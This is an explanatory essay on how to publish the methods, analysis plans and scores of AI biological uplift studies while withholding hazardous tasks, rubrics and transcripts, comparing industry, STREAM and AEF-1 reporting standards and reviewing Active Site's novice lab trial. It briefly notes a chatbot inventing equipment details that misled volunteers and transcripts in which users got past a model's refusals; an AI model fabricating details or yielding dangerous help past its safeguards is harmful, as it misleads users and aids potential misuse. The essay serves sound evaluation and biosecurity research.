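# Publishing the methods, analysis plans and scores of AI biological uplift studies while withholding hazardous content

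## What an uplift study contains and what it means to verify one

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how people with an AI system and people without one perform on the same tasks. The "uplift" is the improvement the AI system adds beyond existing resources such as the internet. Researchers have run such studies on programming, legal work and medicine. In biology, the worry behind them is that a chatbot might help someone with little training do work that leads to a biological weapon. The results are hard to check because the tasks, the scoring guide and the conversations with the chatbot may be dangerous to publish, so outsiders often have to judge a finding without seeing most of the material behind it.

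Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists several usages. RAND, a US research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, meant help to people who intend harm. OpenAI, by contrast, has used the term for differences between one model version and the next. Anyone who reads "no uplift" in a company's report should first find out which of these the company means.

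### A small invented study

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a new chatbot helps novices plan laboratory work. The team recruits 100 first-year biology students, and a computer randomly assigns 50 to a group that may use the chatbot and the internet and 50 to a group that may use only the internet. Random assignment makes this a randomised controlled trial (RCT), the design medical researchers use to test drugs. It spreads talent, motivation and prior knowledge roughly evenly over the two groups, so if their scores differ by more than chance would explain, access to the chatbot is the likely cause.

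Every student gets the same ten written tasks and one day to do them. Two biologists who do not know which group each student was in grade the answers using a rubric, a guide to which answers earn which points. The maximum score is 100. Before starting, the team chose the difference between the two groups' average scores as its primary outcome, the one result that serves as the main test.

The chatbot group averages 46 points and the internet group 40, so the estimated uplift is 6 points. But individual students vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group, and a lucky draw of students could produce a gap of that size by itself. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error of the difference:

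20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 4 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and here it runs from −2 to +14. This range includes zero, so the team reports "no statistically significant uplift".

That sentence is true but very easy to misuse. The interval also includes an uplift of 14 points, which would put the chatbot group a third above the internet group's score. The results from these 100 students can be fairly described as either "We found no significant uplift" or "the chatbot may make novices a third better."

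### What rides on the answer

An uplift study can support releasing a model if it finds no uplift, or restricting the model if it does. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how much policy and developer practice now rely on evaluations of this general kind: the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and developers have adopted voluntary frameworks with risk thresholds. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak or badly reported uplift studies can produce false confidence or trigger needlessly heavy obligations.

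The people who run an uplift study often have a stake in its result. A company that tests its own model earns money if the model is released. Outside researchers may depend on that company for access, and a biosecurity group that has warned about AI for years would see its warnings supported by a finding of uplift. These interests don't make a result wrong, but they do make verifiability important, meaning the extent to which an outsider can check a finding without trusting the people who produced it.

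### The records, and why some of them are dangerous

By the end of the invented study the team holds seven kinds of record:

- the protocol, which sets out who could take part, how long they had, what each group could use, and the exact model version and settings;
- the texts of the ten tasks;
- the rubrics;
- the students' answers;
- the transcripts of the chatbot group's conversations;
- the participant-level scores, one row for each anonymised student;
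- the analysis code that turns those rows into "6 points, −2 to +14".

Transcripts remain important evidence after an uplift study has been scored. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls for several measurements at key points along a laboratory procedure, and gives observations of how people used the AI system the same standing as the numbers. In the paper's own experiment, the chatbot invented details about the laboratory equipment and the volunteers who relied on it became badly confused, which an average score would not have shown.

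In a study of dangerous biology, though, some of these records would help a reader who intended harm. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), is the source of the standard vocabulary for this problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. The risk can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general idea that a capable person could work out alone. A rubric for a hazardous task is a fairly clear example because it states what a correct answer must contain.

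Bostrom's attention hazard is easier to overlook. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among an enormous number of possible routes, most of them bad. Pointing to the promising ones shortens the search even if every detail is already in a library, so "it's all public anyway" is a weaker defence than it sounds. In an uplift study, even a task's title or a chart of the categories where the chatbot helped most may create this hazard.

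Secrecy also carries a risk, because a clumsy attempt to hide something draws attention to its value. Bostrom catalogues these risks but does not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of publishing. Identifying an information hazard in a record is therefore not enough to decide whether to withhold it.

### Four kinds of check

Verifying an uplift study can mean at least four things. Researchers who study the reliability of science already distinguish three of them, which *What is replication?* (2020) calls reproducibility (same data, same analysis), robustness (same data, different analysis) and replicability (new data). A fourth is judging whether the study's tasks measure the danger that people are worried about.

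Recomputing is the most modest form of verification. An outsider runs the team's code on the team's scores and checks whether the results match the reported 46, 40 and interval. This catches bugs, typing errors and miscounted participants, which are common in published research. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a finding that, in fields that require authors to share data and code, about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors.

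The best recent figures on how often published results can be reproduced come from SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers who tested claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Miske and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, examined 600 papers and found that researchers had shared their data for only 144. Of the 143 datasets tested, about 54% reproduced the published result exactly and about 74% reproduced it at least approximately. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 77% of papers reproduced exactly when the original researchers shared both data and code, compared with 11% when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. The papers date from 2009 to 2018 and many journals have tightened their rules since, so these rates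 can't be applied directly to uplift studies.

Reanalysing means making different, equally defensible choices about the same scores. Suppose five students in the internet group, who averaged 67 points, admit afterwards that they used a chatbot at home. The team keeps them in, as medical trials usually do, because dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the groups. Perhaps these five were simply the strongest students. A critic drops them because they used what their group was meant to go without. The internet group's average falls to 37 and the uplift rises to 9 points. If the spread of scores stays the same, the interval now runs from about 1 to 17. Because the interval no longer includes zero, the result changes from "no significant uplift" to "significant uplift".

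The same thing happens with real data. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel and colleagues gave the data behind each of 100 studies to at least five independent analysts. About a third of the reanalyses were within a narrow margin of the original effect size. According to the Center for Open Science, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. To reanalyze an uplift study this way, an outsider needs one row of data per participant, with a note of who broke the rules, because the work can't be done from the two group averages.

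Recomputing and reanalysing both take the scores as given, so neither would detect it if the two biologists graded carelessly. To check the grading, somebody has to regrade the answers, which requires both the answers and the rubric.

Repeating a study with new participants guards against chance results. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted this for 274 published claims. For 55% of the claims, the repeat produced a statistically significant result in the original pattern. The Center for Open Science reports that effects in the repeats averaged less than half their original size. A team repeating an uplift study needs its protocol, tasks, rubrics and original model.

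The last of these may no longer exist. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Another pointed out that an uplift study, unlike a benchmark, can't simply be rerun on the next model, because each run needs new participants. Even reusing the same participants would not give a fair comparison, because six months later people are better at using chatbots. Repetition is therefore the check that outsiders are least likely to get, which makes the other checks more important.

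Judging the tasks means judging their construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is claimed to measure. A student can write an excellent plan and be very bad at lab work, so if the ten tasks reward fluent writing, a chatbot will raise scores without making anyone more dangerous. The tasks could also leave out the step where novices really get stuck, and then a chatbot that helps with that step will look harmless. Someone who knows the biology has to read the tasks to find these flaws, because no amount of score data can reveal them.

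| Record | Recomputing | Reanalysing | Repeating | Judging the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | helps | needed | needed | needed |
| Task texts | no | no | needed | needed |
| Rubrics | no | only to regrade | needed | needed |
| Answers | no | only to regrade | no | helps |
| Chat transcripts | no | helps | no | helps |
| Participant-level scores | needed | needed | helps | no |
| Analysis code | needed | helps | helps | no |

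Recomputing and most reanalysis use numbers and code, which contain hardly any biology. Unfortunately, repeating the study and judging its tasks require the texts and rubrics, which are the records a careful team is most likely to withhold. Success on the easy checks can't replace the hard ones, because the Center for Open Science reports that different measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related across SCORE.

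### What practitioners find hard

Much of what goes wrong in uplift studies is never published, so Paskov and colleagues interviewed people with first-hand experience of running them. (RAND published an earlier version of their paper in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*.) They approached 53 people and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Only one worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology, with a median of 110 participants. Nine studies were already public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. The sample is small and self-selected, but three in 16 is a lot of missing evidence if the pattern holds more widely.

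Several of the difficulties they describe affect what a checker would want to see. Control groups cheat, since anybody with an internet connection can find a chatbot, whereas the control group in a drug trial probably cannot get the drug. The invented study's five rule-breakers are therefore realistic. Participants also know whether they have an AI system, and their expectations may change how they work. Their skill with chatbots varies too. The interviewee from the AI company thought complete beginners would show little uplift, but that the same people might succeed after six months of practice. If a study records none of this, a reader cannot tell whether low uplift reflects a weak model or inexperienced users.

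Other worries concern how far a result generalizes. Researchers have to pick one route to harm, and one interviewee stressed that finding no uplift on that route does not rule it out on others. The same person complained that people confuse how well users do with a model today with how well they would do a few years after its release, once they have learned to use it. Release decisions often depend on this later performance, but an uplift study measures only current performance.

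A study can also be hard to verify simply because too little information about it is published. One interviewee described trying to work out what a study had involved from model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Knowing the length of a task seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so security does not look like a good reason for leaving it out.

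The proposed remedies are modest. Researchers can write publication rights into their contracts, though whether a company agrees depends on which side needs the other more. Advisory boards of scientists and security specialists could review a study for hazardous content before publication. The interviewees mostly saw documentation as a question of how much detail to give each audience, with fuller reports for readers under controlled access.

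## Which parts of a study can be published safely

To decide how much detail each audience gets, a research team has to assess how much each of its records would help someone do harm and how much it would help someone check the result.

The table below does this for the invented study of 100 students, using Bostrom's concepts of information hazard and attention hazard. It also includes the summary results, which the team would put in its paper.

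| Record | Hazard | What an outsider can check with it | What the team can probably publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Low, unless it names materials, laboratory steps or ways around a model's safeguards | Whether the comparison between groups was fair | Nearly all of it |
| Task texts | High: they show what specialists think is worth testing | Whether the tasks measure the danger | Number, format, broad category, perhaps one redacted or invented sample |
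| Rubrics | Very high: they state the correct answers | Whether points went to real competence | Who wrote them, and how other experts checked them |
| Answers | High for good answers, lower for poor ones | Whether the graders scored fairly | Format and typical length |
| Chat transcripts | High if the chatbot helped or if users got past its refusals | How people used the chatbot, and where it misled them | Counts of messages and refusals |
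| Participant-level scores | Low, apart from privacy and revealing column labels | The reported averages, and other ways of analysing them | One total per person, with group and any rule-breaking |
| Analysis code | Very low once the task names are out | Whether the calculation was right | All of it |
| Summary results | Low for a small effect, higher for a large one | How big the effect was and how uncertain | Averages and intervals |

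Scoring rubrics are dangerous to publish even if every participant failed, because they describe the correct answers. The danger of publishing transcripts depends much more on the study's result, since conversations with a very helpful chatbot may come close to an instruction manual.

When scores and code reveal hazardous information, it is usually through labels, such as column headings that can identify the hazardous tasks. Replacing the task names with random letters fixes most of this problem, and the outsider can still recompute the averages of 46 and 40. The team also has to consider privacy, since first-year students in one department might recognise each other from an age and a course.

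Besides task length, evaluators sometimes leave other harmless details of a protocol unreported. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the plan for an international group of biological evaluators, gives the example of a model's reasoning-effort setting. Running a model on "high" instead of "max" can change its score, but evaluators do not always report which they used.

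A description of the dangerous records can partly replace their contents. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators with a hazardous dataset explain how they made and validated it, and supply metadata and possibly synthetic examples. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who must fix the problems evaluators find.

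### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The most detailed sorting of this kind comes from the AI companies. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out what the Forum's member firms think evaluators should publish, share with trusted experts, or keep private. It covers uplift studies, benchmarks (fixed sets of questions put directly to a model) and red-teaming (experts probing a model for dangerous behaviour). Under what the Forum calls a precautionary approach, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this creates no information or attention hazard.

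| Tier | Item | The Forum's advice | Tier depends on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Public | Research question | State it, leaving out hazardous detail | No |
| 1 | Scientific domain | Name the field, and perhaps a broad sub-field | No |
| 1 | High-level methods | Give the type of study and its general content | No |
| 1 | Public benchmark methods | Report in full | No |
| 1 | Participant profile | Describe expertise in biology and experience with the AI | No |
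| 1 | Models tested | Name them, without drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones | Yes |
| 1 | Task examples | Publish harmless ones and present them as low-risk | Yes |
| 1 | Analysis methodology | Explain enough for readers to assess the numbers critically | Yes |
| 1 | Key high-level findings | Give accuracy, human performance and overall risk level | Yes |
| 1 | Public benchmark results | Report in full | No |
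| 1 | Study limitations | Cover statistical power, bias and how far the result generalises | No |
| 2: Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models | Share with key experts; keep the most severe mostly private | Yes |
| 2 | In-depth methods | Share with trusted experts, or for uplift studies possibly nobody | No |
| 2 | Detailed analysis and interpretation | Share what the results imply about real harm | Yes |
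| 2 | High-level model enhancements | Describe added tools or extra training | Yes |
| 3: Private | Specific model vulnerabilities | Tell only those who need to act, at least until a fix | Yes |
| 3 | Training data | Withhold data that made a model better at biology tests | No |
| 3 | Private datasets | Limit to developers, evaluators and security agencies who need them | No |

A threat model, in this table, is a description of who might cause harm, with what resources and by which route.

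The Forum marks eight of the 18 items as results-dependent, but the true number is slightly higher because its footnotes let evaluators withhold the sub-field or describe participants vaguely if the findings make those details sensitive.

The Forum does not say which category covers participant-level scores, transcripts or analysis code, which are among the most important records for checking an uplift study. A team could argue that scores and code are part of the "analysis methodology" and publish them, or equally that they are "in-depth methods" and withhold them.

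The Forum thinks most publicly available evaluations benefit from open discussion of their methods, but says that the in-depth methods of uplift studies should stay within trusted networks or remain private. Its general reasons for restricting methods are that some involve hazardous data and others are proprietary. Neither reason applies to details such as how long participants had for their tasks or whether the graders knew who had used AI. Active Site, a research organisation that ran a laboratory trial with novices, published its methods in detail, so at least one team judged this safe.

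The Forum also reports a view held by "some experts" about inability claims, which are claims that a model lacks a certain capability. Developers use such claims in safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. These experts think every category of information should be more open when a developer makes one, since the evaluator has already checked that the dangerous capability is absent and outsiders need detail to review the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, by contrast, the Forum says researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall risk level. (Reassuring results would then reach the public with more detail than alarming ones.)

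The first half of that argument holds for some records but not others. If a chatbot gave no useful help, its transcripts are probably safer to publish, but the rubric is as dangerous as before. The reasoning is also circular, because the extra openness rests on the finding that outsiders are supposed to be checking. If the team underestimated the model, the transcripts it released as harmless may contain useful help it missed. So a claim that the model can't help is a good reason to publish more about participants, methods and scores, but a weak reason to publish tasks and answers.

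### STREAM: leaving things out in front of a witness

A different approach is to specify what a reader needs and then make exceptions for danger. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

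- threat relevance (3 criteria), including what score would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability;
- test construction and grading (9), including who graded and how closely they agreed;
- elicitation (3), meaning how the testers drew out the model's best performance;
- model performance (3), including uncertainty and the number of runs;
- baseline performance (5), usually the scores of human experts;
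- interpretation (5), including what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For the criterion on example questions, the minimum is one test item with a sample answer. The full point also requires the developer to say whether the item is representative. Developers get credit only for details in the model report itself.

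STREAM allows developers to black out large parts of an example question if what remains still shows how complex the task is. They may also omit other sensitive details without losing points if they give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and that party makes a statement about them in the model report, which McCaslin and colleagues call an attestation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, has written more generally that third-party assessments may help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims.

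With an attestation, readers have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the reviewer is competent, independent and willing to be blunt. A developer that wants credibility should ask for a statement like "we read the elicitation details and would have tested the model the same way", which is much stronger evidence than "we received the elicitation details".

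McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a very poor test and still get full marks for describing it perfectly, but readers could then see how poor the test was.

The standard does not fully cover uplift studies either. An appendix gives provisional advice based on interviews with people who have run such studies, and hardly any of the information it recommends disclosing is biological. Evaluators should disclose as much about the task design as information hazards allow, including how they chose the task, why they picked those measurements and whether they consulted domain experts. They should also report participants' earlier experience with AI, any training in its use, the models and extra tools available, and whether safeguards were on.

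Other standard-setters have left the same gap. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments from ten jurisdictions, excludes human uplift studies from its scope. The British government's AISI describes what evaluators should share as an open question, because openness about methods can make concerning capabilities easier to replicate. NTI's working group includes uplift studies and plans a common reporting template, but its members may discuss only public information, so they can agree on which fields a report should have but cannot examine what was withheld.

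### What three companies disclosed

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most benchmarks, two analysts graded separately and then all three authors met to settle disagreements, but the Gemini report had only one initial grader. The authors sent the grades to the companies and considered objections before making the grades final.

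When each criterion is judged by the best example in any of the reports, the companies fully met eight of 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet seven. Individual benchmarks did worse. The best-documented benchmark in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have overturned the conclusion.

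Security can explain only some of these omissions. The Gemini report gave no human expert scores, although they were available for the benchmarks it used. Its chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although on one of the tests the experts had faced a harder answer format than the model.

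A test's answer format is harmless to publish, and it can greatly affect what the scores show. For the o3 report, OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's format was probably too easy to show the real progress between the models. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, in which OpenAI had disclosed the format it used. Without that disclosure, readers would have had no way to suspect a problem.

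These grades are limited as evidence. All three authors also helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could grade differently. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, and the three models are now well out of date. The grades also exclude uplift studies, as STREAM v1 does, so the Claude 4 report's controlled trial of AI help with planning and acquiring biological weapons received no grade, although that kind of evidence matters most here.

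### AEF-1: letting the evaluator hold the pen

SecureBio also tests unreleased models for biological risk and publishes reports, including one on GPT-5.5. It follows AEF-1, a standard it helped develop as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. It has explained how it applies each part of the standard.

The developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and may point out confidential business information for removal, but it cannot redact results to hide performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous material, which it identifies by checking a set of content that models should refuse to provide, consulting academics, civil society and governments, or both. When it redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

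Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides the name of a virus or the study's most important result. The evaluator can explain in one sentence what kind of information was removed, though readers still have to trust that explanation.

SecureBio adds some practices of its own to AEF-1. It reports performance only as overall summary statistics, so that developers can't identify particular tasks and tune their models to them. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. Both practices make sense for a benchmark that SecureBio wants to use again.

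If a team applied SecureBio's summary-only rule literally to an uplift study, nobody could reanalyse the results, because two averages are not enough. Publishing each participant's total score would reveal more than the rule allows but still fit its purpose, because a file with one total for each of 100 students gives a developer no information about any single task.

### What the law says about redaction

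California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, lets developers redact the safety documents it requires them to publish. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the character of their redactions and justify them in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. They must keep the unredacted information for five years.

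The retention rule makes a false justification risky, since an investigator can later compare it with the unredacted original. The rule helps ordinary readers much less, because they see only the justification. The duties apply only to developers, so a university team running its own uplift trial can redact whatever it chooses.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, relies more on the regulator. Signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries of these reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The measure on public summaries does not require them to give a reason for each removal. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation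 and Science notes that the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The AI Office may be able to judge from the full report whether an evaluation does so, but members of the public mostly cannot tell from the summary.

### Three borderline items

**Scores by stage of work.** Suppose the ten tasks in the invented study cover five stages of a project, worth 20 points each. The internet group averages 8 points on every stage, for a total of 40. The chatbot group averages 8 on four stages and 14 on the fifth, for a total of 46. The overall difference is still 6 points, but all of it comes from one stage, where the chatbot group scored 75% higher. If novices normally get stuck at that stage, the overall difference badly understates the danger.

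This breakdown by stage would be very useful to a risk assessor, but also to someone deciding which part of the work to give to a chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum would probably put it in the second tier as detailed analysis, while SecureBio's rule would exclude it. STREAM has no criterion for stages, though it encourages developers to publish full distributions and asks for results under different test conditions. A reasonable compromise is to publish the five differences with letters in place of the stage names and give the key to trusted reviewers. The public would then learn that the benefit is concentrated in one stage, but not which one. The letters must be assigned at random, because readers could easily identify the stages if they were listed in the order of the work.

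The Forum gives conflicting advice on whether to name an especially capable model. It wants evaluators to reveal a model's identity if the model is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help reduce the risk. It also says they should not publish which model they tested if the results show an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. Both rules apply to a public model with such a vulnerability.

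McCaslin and colleagues require reports to give the exact model version, without which nobody can repeat a study or connect it to a product. Naming the model seems right in most cases, as long as the report leaves out how the testers got the dangerous help. Reporting that a model scored highly with its safeguards off doesn't tell readers how to switch them off. Temporarily withholding the name is most justified when the developer can fix the problem, and the Forum suggests sharing vulnerabilities more widely after a patch or a set period such as 12 months. Waiting achieves less with an open-weight model, since the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

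The Forum and STREAM agree that benchmark reports should include a redacted sample question, but the companies in the 2025 comparison didn't include one. OpenAI did in a 2024 study of AI and biological threats, so this is possible. STREAM's invented example removes the organism and the technical content but keeps the instructions, the approximate length of the missing passages and a note that the question is of about average difficulty.

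A sample question with the organism's name blacked out shows readers whether the test requires recall or planning, and whether an answer takes one line or several pages. It also reveals what kind of goal the evaluators thought worth testing, which redacting the name doesn't hide. For the most sensitive tasks, ISED's synthetic example is safer. The team writes a new question with the same structure on a harmless subject. An outside expert who has seen the real tasks should confirm that the new question resembles them, because it could be much better than anything in the study.

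### Who decides what to cut

The standards conflict most over unfavourable findings. Under the Forum's approach, a developer that finds a dangerous capability may publish little more than a risk level. Under AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it, a developer can't remove a finding for being unfavourable. Neither standard would allow a working recipe to be published, but they differ over who decides what counts as one.

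The best argument for the Forum's caution is that publication can't be undone, whereas a withheld appendix can still be released later. Facts that look harmless separately may also be dangerous together, and a company's staff may know about weaknesses in its model that an outside evaluator has missed. But the company also has a product to sell, which gives it an incentive to call an embarrassing result too hazardous to publish.

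STREAM lets a company decide what to leave out of its report but requires it to show that material to someone else. This suits reports written on commercial deadlines, and a company can adopt it without handing over its evaluations. SecureBio's approach gives an outsider control of the analysis and the text. This protects better against flattering edits, although SecureBio still needs companies to give it access to their unreleased models.

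A developer's case for withholding parts of an uplift study is weakest for the numerical results. The effect size, its interval and the participants' total scores contain no instructions, even when they are alarming. A large effect may attract attention to a model, but so does announcing a high risk level, which the Forum is willing to publish. A developer that wants to withhold the effect size as well should first have to persuade an outside reviewer, who should then state publicly, in a sentence, whether the missing number would change the conclusion.

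## Preregistration and analysis plans

Readers can't tell from a published effect size how many other ways the team could have calculated it. In the invented study, the uplift was statistically significant only if the team dropped the five students who broke the rules. Readers need to know whether the team decided how to treat those students before it saw the results, and a dated plan can show this with hardly any biology in it.

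### What each kind of plan fixes

A preregistration is a dated record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and methods that researchers file before the study begins. It fixes the major choices: the primary outcome, the number of participants, what each group may use and the main statistical test. If the invented team had registered "we will analyse everyone we randomise", a critic could still exclude the five participants who broke the rules, but everyone would know which analysis the team had planned before the study.

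A statistical analysis plan is longer than a preregistration. It lists the exact tests and the rules for handling data, including how the team will treat missing answers, which subgroups it will look at and how it will calculate intervals. The English hospital trust NNUH (2026) tells its researchers to write these methods down before any formal analysis. The plan can form part of the study protocol, though the University of Dundee (2025) notes that it is usually a separate document.

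Researchers often finalize analysis plans after a study has started, and this is normal in medicine. The *DESIGNATION Statistical Analysis Plan* (2025), for a trial of ventilator settings during surgery, reached its final version after patients had begun enrolling. A plan needs to be final before unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which group. Until then, an analyst might see that five students in a chatbot study broke the rules, but can't tell whether excluding them would raise or lower the chatbot's measured benefit.

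In a registered report, a journal's referees review the plan before the researchers collect any data. If they approve it, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the team sticks to the plan. A registered report fixes the same choices as a preregistration and also removes the choice of whether to publish.

Registered reports would suit uplift studies in principle, but peer review of a plan can take months. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, according to a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) by an organiser of a large laboratory trial. The post also proposes a separate series of in-depth trials, perhaps two a year. A journal could review the plan for one of these before the models it will test exist.

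Promising to publish a study regardless of its result conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's advice, under which evaluators may reveal little beyond a risk level once a model crosses a danger threshold. A journal could avoid this conflict by limiting its promise to the methods and numerical results, and leaving the tasks to a separate security review.

### Writing a plan without revealing the tasks

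For the invented study, most of the plan would fit on an index card:

- **Primary outcome:** difference in average total score over tasks A to J, each worth 10 points
- **Sample:** 100 first-year students, 50 in each group
- **Test:** two-sided t-test at the 5% level
- **Exclusions:** none after randomisation, with a second analysis that drops anyone who broke the rules
- **Missing work:** an unanswered task scores zero

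Publishing the analysis plan before the study begins rules out most of the ways the team could steer its result, and somebody looking for help with a pathogen would learn nothing from the plan.

Pass marks are harder to publish safely. In a laboratory study, "success" usually means making enough of something at sufficient quality, and publishing those thresholds tells a reader what competent work looks like. For a hazardous task, a team could register "success as defined in our confidential rubric", but without some way to prove the rubric stayed the same, the team could quietly change it later.

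### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, mostly avoided this problem by choosing harmless tasks. Its trial was the largest public one of its kind when the results appeared in February 2026. The team documented its plans, and its changes to them, unusually well, so the trial is a good test of what registration achieves.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. A computer assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture,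 molecular cloning, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA.

The primary outcome was completing all three middle tasks, which the team calls the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the team chose this outcome because somebody who fails any one of the three can't construct a virus from start to finish.

The team preregistered the study on AsPredicted, a website that timestamps short study plans, before participants began work. It registered the statistical analysis plan there separately, after the trial had started but before unblinding, and says it also wrote its analysis code before unblinding. Participants submitted samples under random codes, and staff tested samples from both groups in mixed batches so that they couldn't guess who had used AI.

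AsPredicted's timestamps show when the team registered each plan, but not when the analysts first learned who was in which group, so the later plan is only as trustworthy as the team's account of its blinding. AsPredicted also lets researchers keep an entry private until they choose to release it, so the public may not learn of a study when it is registered.

### The planned result

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The planned test gives P = 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would put four or more of the nine successful people in the AI group about 76% of the time.

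The test was one-sided, meaning it could only show whether AI improved people's performance. A one-sided test requires weaker evidence of improvement than a two-sided test, so a team that chose it after seeing a promising result would be unfairly favoring a positive finding. In this study, the preregistration had already specified a one-sided test.

The plan also covered participants who broke the rules or dropped out. The main analysis included four people in the internet group who admitted using AI and the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues report that excluding the four who admitted using AI changed none of their conclusions.

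The team had registered the difference in completion rates as its measure. The AI group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

### How the power calculation went wrong

Before the trial, the team estimated how many people it needed. It assumed success rates without AI of 53% on cell culture, 58.5% on cloning and 42% on virus production, and rates with AI of 58%, 85.5% and 63%. Multiplying the three rates in each case gives about 13% without AI and 31% with it for the whole sequence. The team expected people who succeed at cell culture to be more likely to succeed at virus production, and adjusting for this raised the figures to 18.8% and 40.4%.

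Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 90% power with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard approximation is:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596) ÷ (0.404 − 0.188)² ≈ 72 people per group

The team's own figure was about 75, so it recruited roughly the right number for the success rates it expected, but the actual rates were far lower. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with 6.6% succeeding in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant roughly 12% succeeding with AI. The chance of detecting a tripling of the odds was 73%.

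"No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help with the core sequence. The trial ruled out the 21.6-point improvement it was designed to detect, since the interval's upper end is 6.9 points, but it did not rule out the equivalent relative improvement. The team had assumed that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.1, and the interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A company could quote the absolute result and a worried biosecurity researcher the relative one, which is a good reason to register whether the effect will be measured as a difference or a ratio, as well as the outcome.

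Other forecasters shared the team's optimism. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were in. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a track record of accurate predictions, gave medians of 8% and 16%.

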